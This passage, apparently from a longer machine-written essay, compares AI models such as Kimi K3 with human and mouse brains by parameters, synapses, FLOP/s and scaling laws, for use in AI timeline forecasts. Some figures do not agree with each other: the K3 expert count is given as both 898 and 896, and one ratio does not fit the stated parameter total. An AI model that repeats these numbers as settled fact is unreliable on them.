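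An error in the growth rate can matter as much as a very large error in the brain estimate. The medium-horizon median is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest runs of 2020. Compute would take 21 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. If the requirement is proportional to brain compute, a forecaster using the slower rate would have to overestimate the brain's FLOP/s by a factor of more than 100,000 to be wrong by the same ten years.

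When compute grows fast, errors in estimates of brain compute shift forecasts only slightly, but that growth may not last. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projects that the growth of training compute will slow within a few years, perhaps by around 2029. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 combine to give growth of about 2.4-fold a year, at which a tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by 2.6 years. If growth fell to 1.3-fold a year, with only her slow rate of algorithmic progress left, the same error would shift it by nearly nine years, and the difference between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain would again matter to forecasters.

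## Comparing artificial neural networks with brains by size

The biological anchors estimate the size of a model that nobody has built, but many existing models have published sizes. Developers can also train a large and a small version of a model on the same data, which anatomists can't do with brains. It should therefore be easier to test whether size measures capacity in artificial networks than in brains.

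The usual mapping matches a network's units with neurons and its parameters with synapses. Most parameters are the weights on a unit's inputs.

### One model on two scales

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). The human cortex has 16 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or about 1.6 × 10^14 synapses in total. A mouse's cortex has a thousandth as many neurons, so it has about 1.6 × 10^11 synapses if the number per neuron is the same.

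Counting units gives nearly the same ratios as counting parameters. Most of K3's parameters are in 92 layers, each containing 898 small sub-networks called experts, and each expert has 3,072 units:

92 × 898 × 3,072 ≈ 254 million units

Each of these units has about 10,750 weights, close to the number of synapses on a cortical neuron. This is presumably a coincidence.

The FLOP/s estimate counts one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At a human pace of roughly five tokens per second, K3 needs 10^12 FLOP/s. But it could run much faster. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports 442 tokens per second for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model, and K3 would need 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s to match that. The table uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. The mouse figure is that number divided by 1,200, the ratio of human to mouse neuron counts.

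| Measure | Kimi K3 ÷ mouse | Kimi K3 ÷ human |
|---|---|---|
| Units, against cortical neurons | 16 | 1/63 |
| All parameters, against cortical synapses | 18 | 1/57 |
| Active parameters, against cortical synapses | 0.65 | 1/1,500 |
| FLOP/s at 5 tokens per second | About 1 | 1/1,000 |
| FLOP/s at 442 tokens per second | 110 | 1/11 |

K3 is therefore anywhere from slightly smaller than a mouse to a tenth of a human. Across Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the bottom right entry ranges from nine times a human to about 1/1,100 of one. The two scales give different sizes because the same parameters can run at very different FLOP/s on different chips, whereas a brain's synapses come with a signalling rate.

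### What the mapping leaves out

K3 uses 3.7 percent of its parameters on any one token, because a routing step picks 16 of the 896 experts in each layer. Similarly, most cortical neurons are silent at any moment. A brain's weight and neuron count measure the whole network, while its glucose use is closer to a measure of the active part.

A model's abilities seem to depend more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses per token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a sparse model with 36 billion parameters from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It nearly matches a dense model with 32 billion parameters trained on the same data, even though the dense model uses all its parameters on every token and the sparse model uses only a seventh as many. This is only one comparison, and the sparse model's improved design may also have helped.

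*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides broader evidence from a test of obscure facts, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Among sparse models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent. If brains are similar, an estimate of how much a brain can store should include neurons that rarely fire.

Numerical precision makes little difference to the K3 comparison, but only because K3 stores each weight in 4 bits, close to the 4.7 bits assumed per synapse. The human cortex would hold 7.5 × 10^14 bits, 67 times K3's 1.1 × 10^13. If K3 used 16 bits per weight, as the largest K2-Horizon model does, the ratio would fall to 17. The extra bits would add little knowledge, however, since estimates cited by Li put the factual knowledge that networks store at only 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

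A larger problem is that artificial networks use the same weights in many places. The first layer of the retina model from Baccus's laboratory has eight filters of 9,000 weights each, or 72,000 parameters, and applies them at 1,296 positions in the image. Nervous tissue can't move a synapse around, so it would need about 93 million synapses to make the same connections. Language models apply the same weights to every token. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes one, Nanbeige 4.2 3B, that also runs each token through the same 22 layers twice, which doubles that part of the computation without adding parameters. The cortex can also reuse synapses when signals loop back through them, but nobody knows how many parameters a given piece of cortex is equivalent to once both kinds of reuse are counted.

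A model can also perform better without being larger if it uses more computation to answer. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four months later, a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering scored 62 percent, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores on an index combining many tests have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. People also do better with more time, so a fair comparison of sizes would have to fix the time allowed.

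Brains and artificial networks differ even more in training data. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2, the trillion-parameter predecessor of K3, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, calculates that a person who read nonstop for 80 years would read about 10 billion words. That is one word for every 16,000 cortical synapses, so K2 was trained on roughly 250,000 times as much text per connection. Sensory input makes up part of the difference. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, estimates a lifetime of sensory input at 10^15 bits after compression, or about 6 bits per cortical synapse.

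### Size within one training recipe

When developers hold the design, the data and the training method fixed, larger networks predict text better, and they do so in a regular way. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. A common form is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model could remove. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated α at 0.34, so a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the second term by a factor of about 2.2. The gain depends on data too, because the third term stays the same however large the network gets.

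Researchers trained four K2-Horizon models, ranging from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. When they divided each model's loss by its value at the end of training, the four curves followed nearly the same path. This division forces the curves to agree only at the end, so their earlier agreement is evidence that large and small networks learn in a similar way. The scaled curves don't show how much lower the larger models' final loss was.

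Size also predicts factual recall across models from different developers. Li tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that the logarithm of size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in recall. The fit can be used to estimate a model's undisclosed size from its answers, with a 90 percent range of about a factor of three either way. The error is similar when brain mass is used to estimate the number of neurons in a mammal whose neurons have not been counted. The very wide range of model sizes improves the fit, as the range of brain sizes does in comparisons of mammals.

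### Size across recipes and years

A model's size is a much weaker guide to its reasoning ability unless one also knows when and how its developers trained it. These scores come from Epoch AI's collection, in which the size of GPT-4 is an estimate.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1,800 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 | 18 |
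| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8 | 61 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 | 74 |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 | 61 |

Hunyuan 4B scored about twice as high as GPT-4 with roughly 1/430 of the parameters. GPT-4 did barely better than guessing, which gives 25 percent on this test. Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. For example, Hunyuan 4B scored 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broader test, well below the 70 percent of the older Qwen2.5 32B.

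Researchers at Tsinghua University call the rise in ability per parameter the Densing Law and attribute it to better designs, training algorithms and data. Li gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months, which would mean an elevenfold gain each year. But in Li's own example, a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 would match a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023, which is a doubling time of about 11 months.

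Li found no such trend for facts. Across 100 models with known release dates, factual recall at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the Densing Law would predict 1.29. A better-designed network can carry out a piece of reasoning in a shorter way, but it still has to store a museum's founding year, because it can't work that out from other facts. Jerison wanted brain weight to measure information-processing capacity, and parameter count does roughly this for the storage of facts but not for reasoning.

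Some of the gain per parameter comes from longer training. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, which took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have trained a model with 88 billion parameters. Developers often prefer the smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

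If this explanation is right, performance should be steadier over time at a fixed amount of training compute than at a fixed size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that it often is. They estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of compute, then checked whether the estimate held for models released in the following months. It held on four of six tests, but on difficult mathematics the score kept rising. The periods were only a few months long, so slow improvement would be hard to see. Compute also predicted scores poorly for models that had not yet had their final training, some of which scored lower than models built with less compute.

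### How far the comparison with mammals goes

A scaling law fitted to one training recipe does not apply to another, much as a neuronal scaling rule fitted to rodents does not apply to primates. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), states that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its predecessor from a year earlier, and attributes the gain to changes in design, training and data.

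Many AI models, such as DeepSeek's version of Qwen, are modified copies of a few originals, so statistical comparisons of models need something like the corrections biologists make for shared ancestry when comparing species.

The two kinds of law differ in what they predict. A neuronal scaling rule estimates the number of neurons in a brain from its mass, while a scaling law for artificial networks predicts a network's performance from its number of parameters. Developers already know the number of parameters exactly, and nobody has a law anywhere near as precise for predicting an animal's performance from its number of neurons. Rodents also can't adopt primates' way of packing neurons, whereas a developer can copy a rival's improved recipe within months, so a model's release date may be a better guide to its recipe than its maker is.

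### Do direct comparisons assume their conclusion?

Millidge estimated that the human cortex has 16 trillion synapses, allowing 1,000 for each of its 16 billion neurons, and that two language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, have 400 to 700 billion of them. The largest language models he considered had about 500 billion parameters; Google's PaLM had 540 billion. He judged such models to be about as good as people at language, within a factor of ten or so, and concluded that a parameter and a synapse are roughly equivalent.

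The match depends on the low synapse count. Millidge gives the language areas 6 percent of the cortex, which is 960 billion parameters on his assumptions and nearly 10 trillion with 10,000 synapses per neuron. The method also does badly on the senses. It assigns 700 billion to a trillion parameters to hearing, but OpenAI's Whisper, which has 1.2 billion, transcribes speech almost as well as people do. For vision, it implies that models would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times larger to match people, although Millidge thought they were already closer to human performance than that. He suggests that artificial networks gain from reusing weights, or that the brain solves a harder problem. Either explanation could be right, and both are reasons to doubt the one-to-one mapping.

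Cannell argues more from physics. He estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 simple operations per second, about as many as one graphics chip, but has about a thousand times the chip's memory. Storing a brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 chips, which could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. He also argues that brains and artificial networks have arrived at similar solutions, since networks trained on images develop edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex. This is good evidence that early vision is close to the most efficient design, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the brain is.

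Critics object that such comparisons assume their conclusion. One reader parodied Cannell's argument as asking how much brain it takes to simulate a brain and answering that it takes one. A similar objection applies to estimates that start from a language model's size, because they assume the model already has all the capacity human language needs, which is the hardest part of the question. Another critic suggests that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because groups of synapses, and perhaps groups of neurons, may work together as a single connection.

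The charge of circularity is fair for Millidge's language comparison, which derives the exchange rate from a judgement that the model matches people and a guess about the tissue involved. It is less fair when someone uses that rate to predict a new case, because the prediction can fail, as it did for hearing. One of Cannell's projections has now failed too. He thought scaling laws implied that a model would need slightly more than 10^14 parameters to reach roughly human test scores, but K3 does very well on such tests with a thirty-sixth of that number.

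### Does AI need brain-scale hardware?

K3 scored 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two were within a point of each other on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. K3 was further behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with 43.5 percent against 53.3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. K3's size is therefore a useful guide to how large a model must be to reach recent levels of performance, even though the closed models' sizes are secret.

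A machine can therefore do much skilled intellectual work with 1/57 as many parameters as the human cortex has synapses. A parameter and a synapse could still contribute equally if this work used less than 2 percent of the cortex, but that share seems too low, since Millidge estimates that language areas alone take up about 6 percent. The evidence therefore suggests that a parameter does more than a synapse in work with text and code. This comparison provides little evidence about controlling a body or learning continuously from experience, which the brain also does.

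Even at 442 tokens per second, running K3 takes less than 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than a tenth of the usual estimate for the brain. Its 4-bit weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200 chips, the type used to train K2-Horizon. At one byte per synapse, storing the human cortex would take more than 1,100 of these chips.

Training takes much more computation. K2 used 32 billion parameters per token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what Cotra estimates a brain performs while growing up. On hardware running at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the rate of one brain, the training would have taken 94 years.
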